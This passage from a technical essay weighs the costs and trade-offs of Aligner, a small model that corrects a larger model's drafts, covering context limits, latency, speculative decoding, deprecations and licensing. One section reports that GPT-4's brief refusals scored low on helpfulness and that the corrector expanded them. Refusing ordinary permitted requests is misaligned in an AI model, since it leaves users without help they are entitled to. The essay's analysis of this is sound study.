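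Aligner's training and generation settings both list a maximum of 2,048 tokens. If this covers the input and output together, and the question and instruction take 100, Aligner can correct a draft of at most about 970 tokens without shortening it. Fable 5.2 can write up to 128,000 tokens in one request. A corrector for long reports needs a base model with a longer context, and training examples about as long as those reports. Otherwise, the software has to split the draft into sections, and the corrector can't check whether the sections are consistent.

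When the user replies, the developer also has to decide whether the earlier turns sent back to the upstream model should include the draft or the correction as its previous answer. The correction is usually better, because the user has read it and may ask about something that wasn't in the draft.

With Fable 5.2, it matters when the developer replaces the draft with the corrected answer. Anthropic ties each encrypted block of reasoning to the messages before it, and the API returns an error if those messages later change. As Anthropic describes the rule, replacing the draft before the next request should be safe, but replacing it later would invalidate the reasoning that followed. The developer could remove that reasoning and continue, but the model would lose access to it. Ji and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work, so Aligner's results don't show how corrections affect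 later answers.

Developers can also adjust a trained corrector with instructions. Ji and colleagues told Aligner to prioritise empathy, helpfulness or harmlessness, without training it further. On GPT-4's drafts, these instructions improved empathy scores by 17.7%, helpfulness scores by 21.7% and harmlessness scores by 0.2% compared with Aligner's usual corrections. On drafts from Llama3-70B-Instruct, the corresponding gains were 21.8%, 14.0% and 2.1%.

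This could let one corrector serve several products, such as a support line that needs warmer answers and a legal service that needs more restrained ones. The experiment didn't include an instruction to change as little as possible, which would be especially useful when the upstream model is strong.

### Short drafts and refusals

When Aligner corrected drafts from closed models, more than half of its output was often new text. The table uses the average lengths that Ji and colleagues report. The last column gives the smallest possible share of new text, assuming that Aligner copied each draft in full exactly once.

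| Upstream model | Draft | Corrected answer | New text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.8 | 128.4 | at least 38% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.1 | 91.9 | at least 26% |
| Claude 2 | 26.5 | 89.7 | at least 70% |

The edit distance between two texts is at least the difference in their lengths. For Claude 2, the average edit distance was therefore at least 2.4 times the length of the average draft, compared with a quarter of the draft's length in the sink example. Aligner mostly wrote new text, guided by the question and a short draft, rather than copying the draft and editing it.

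A draft may contribute very little, as in the one-sentence GPT-4 refusal mentioned earlier. A user asked for brothels in Tokyo that accept foreigners, and GPT-4 replied, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." Aligner-13B expanded this seven-word reply to 97 words. It kept the refusal, added that sex with minors or without consent is illegal, and suggested local events and community groups as ways to meet people.

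The draft supplied only the decision to refuse. The corrector had to provide everything else from its own knowledge, including the claim that the establishments were illegal. It also brought up minors and consent, which the user hadn't mentioned. The argument that a draft saves capacity barely applies here, although a polite refusal with some general advice is fairly easy for a small model to write.

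Another GPT-4 example fits the copying account better. Asked for a clever way to insult someone's intelligence, GPT-4 suggested a remark and then advised treating people with respect. Aligner-7B removed the remark, kept the advice almost word for word and suggested a constructive way to disagree.

Much of Aligner's benefit to GPT-4 may come from expanding its refusals. Ji and colleagues found that GPT-4's refusals scored low on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and that Aligner-7B improved them by adding information. They considered whether the judge simply preferred longer answers, and pointed out that Aligner shortened the answers of several open models. But it lengthened the answers of all three closed models.

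In a blind comparison, human judges scored Aligner-2B's corrections of GPT-4's answers about the same as GPT-4 did as a judge. Humans gave 14.0% for helpfulness and 25.4% for harmlessness, while GPT-4 gave 12.5% and 29.2%. The gains therefore don't come from a bias unique to GPT-4 as a judge, though people may also prefer longer answers.

A developer first has to decide whether short refusals need correcting. If a refusal is right, a fixed message that points to a relevant source of help may be enough. If it is wrong, the user needs the answer that the upstream model did not give, and a small corrector may not be able to produce it.

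Some refusals now come from separate safety classifiers instead of the model. Anthropic's API marks these with a stop reason of "refusal", and the response may contain no draft. Anthropic recommends retrying on another Claude model, which usually produces an answer. The software should check the stop reason before it calls the corrector, which may otherwise receive an empty draft and write the whole answer itself.

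### Delay and cost

Suppose the API takes half a second to respond and then writes 80 tokens a second, so a 400-token draft is complete after 5.5 seconds. Without a corrector, the user starts reading after half a second. A corrector that needs the whole draft can't start until 5.5 seconds, and if it writes a 400-token answer at the same speed, it finishes at 10.5 seconds.

The corrector can shorten the wait by correcting each sentence while the upstream model writes the next, without sending the corrections back. This needs only one request and no prefilling. Ji and colleagues suggest a version of Aligner that works on segments in parallel. However, the upstream model continues from its own uncorrected text. If the corrector removes the vinegar from one sentence, the next may still explain how long to leave the mixture in the sink.

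Another option is to use the draft as a guess at the corrected answer. This is a form of speculative decoding, sometimes called aggressive decoding. A transformer normally needs one pass through its layers for each token it writes, but it can check many proposed tokens in a single pass. The procedure is:

1. The software gives the corrector the whole draft as a proposed output.
2. In one pass, the corrector computes its preferred token at every position.
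3. The software accepts the draft up to the first disagreement and uses the corrector's token there.
4. The corrector continues one token at a time until its output matches a later part of the draft.
5. The software proposes the rest of the draft from that point, and the process repeats.

In the sink example, the first pass accepts "Rinse the sink first" and replaces "mix" with "use". The second pass produces "bleach", which matches the draft again. The next three passes produce "without", "any" and "vinegar". The sixth accepts "and scrub it well" and ends the answer. Ordinary decoding would take fourteen passes, counting the one that ends the answer.

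If the corrector always picks its most likely token, both methods produce the same text, apart from small numerical differences. If it samples, the software can preserve the corrector's usual probabilities: accept each proposed token with the probability the corrector gives it, and otherwise sample from the remaining tokens. Any frequency penalty also has to apply during the checks.

If each edit takes four passes, a 400-token draft with ten small edits needs about 41 passes, including the first check, or roughly half a second at 80 passes a second. This estimate is optimistic because checking a long passage takes somewhat longer than writing one token. The method saves much less time when the corrector expands a refusal, because most of the text is new.

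The table compares the designs for a 100-token question and a 400-token answer of 20 equal sentences. The corrector writes 80 tokens a second and returns text of the same length. Costs are based on Claude Opus 5.5's prices and exclude reasoning and the cost of running the corrector. The last two rows apply only if the API allows the method, which Anthropic's current rules make difficult or impossible.

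| Design | Requests | API cost | First text | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corrector | 1 | 0.8 cents | 0.5 s | 5.5 s |
| Whole answer | 1 | 0.8 cents | 5.5 s | 10.5 s |
| Whole answer, with the draft as a guess | 1 | 0.8 cents | 5.5 s | about 6 s |
| Sentences, without feedback | 1 | 0.8 cents | 0.75 s | 5.75 s |
| Sentences, with feedback | 20 | 3.1 cents | 0.75 s | 20 s |
| Token by token | 400 | 49 cents | 0.5 s | over 3 minutes |

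The last two designs cost more because every request resends the question and the answer so far. Prompt caching, where the provider charges less for repeated text, could reduce this cost but not the delay from starting so many requests.

Faster drafts also shorten the total wait. Anthropic offers a fast mode for some models that writes up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second at twice the price. At 2.5 times the speed, the 400-token draft would take 2 seconds instead of 5. If the upstream model reasons for half a minute before answering, the extra seconds for correction matter less.

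One alternative to a small corrector is to have the upstream model revise its own draft. At the same prices, reading the question and draft and writing 400 new tokens adds about 1 cent. A small corrector has to cost less than that per answer, or produce better corrections, to justify the work of training and running it. A corrector that handles only a few requests may cost more per answer, because its hardware costs money even when idle.

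### When the upstream model changes

A corrector can outlast the model it was built for. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI scheduled GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo to shut down on October 23, 2026. By November, neither was on its list of upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that both had shut down on schedule. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated access to retired models, but new users can't expect to reproduce Aligner's results on GPT-4 through the standard API.

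Newer models don't last long either. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after the date in that version's name, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but lists October 14 as the notice date for these two, three months before they close. It also changed its recommended replacement for GPT-5 from GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer to GPT-6.1 Sol by November.

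Three months is a short time to collect drafts, edit them, and train and test a new corrector. Using a dated version of the upstream model prevents unannounced changes, but only until the provider retires that version. The developer should keep a fixed set of questions and, when a new version appears, compare its drafts with the corrector's edited versions. A change in the average length or edit distance is an early warning, but only a quality check can show whether the corrector now makes the drafts worse.

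That check needs more examples as the upstream model improves. In the earlier break-even table, the highest tolerable harm rate was 1.6% when 95% of drafts were good. Measuring a rate that low to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,400 good drafts. If the corrector fails, the software can send drafts straight to users until a new corrector is ready.

The main alternative, fine-tuning the closed model itself, is also becoming less available. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and from January 6, 2027, existing customers won't be able to start new training jobs. Models they have already fine-tuned will work until OpenAI shuts down the underlying model. An external corrector doesn't depend on a fine-tuning service like this, and the developer can move it to another provider.

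### Whether the terms allow training

Providers may restrict the use of their models' outputs as training data. Anthropic prohibits "illicit distillation", its term for extracting a model's capabilities to train another model without authorization. It isn't obvious whether training a corrector counts. In a triple with a human correction, Claude's draft is only the input. In an identity example, the draft is also the target, so the corrector learns to reproduce Claude's text. If Claude writes the corrections, the corrector learns editing directly from Claude.

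A corrector is meant to improve the provider's model, not replace it, but that doesn't give a developer permission to train one. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect distillation, and a developer who requests tens of thousands of drafts could attract attention. Getting written permission before collecting the data is safer than arguing about the definition afterwards.

Using published data may not solve the problem. GPT-4 wrote many of the corrections in Aligner's dataset, which Ji and colleagues released under a licence that forbids commercial use. A company could instead collect drafts from open models whose licences allow it and pay people to edit them. The corrector would then have to work on the closed model's drafts too, and the company would need to test this without adding those drafts to the training data.
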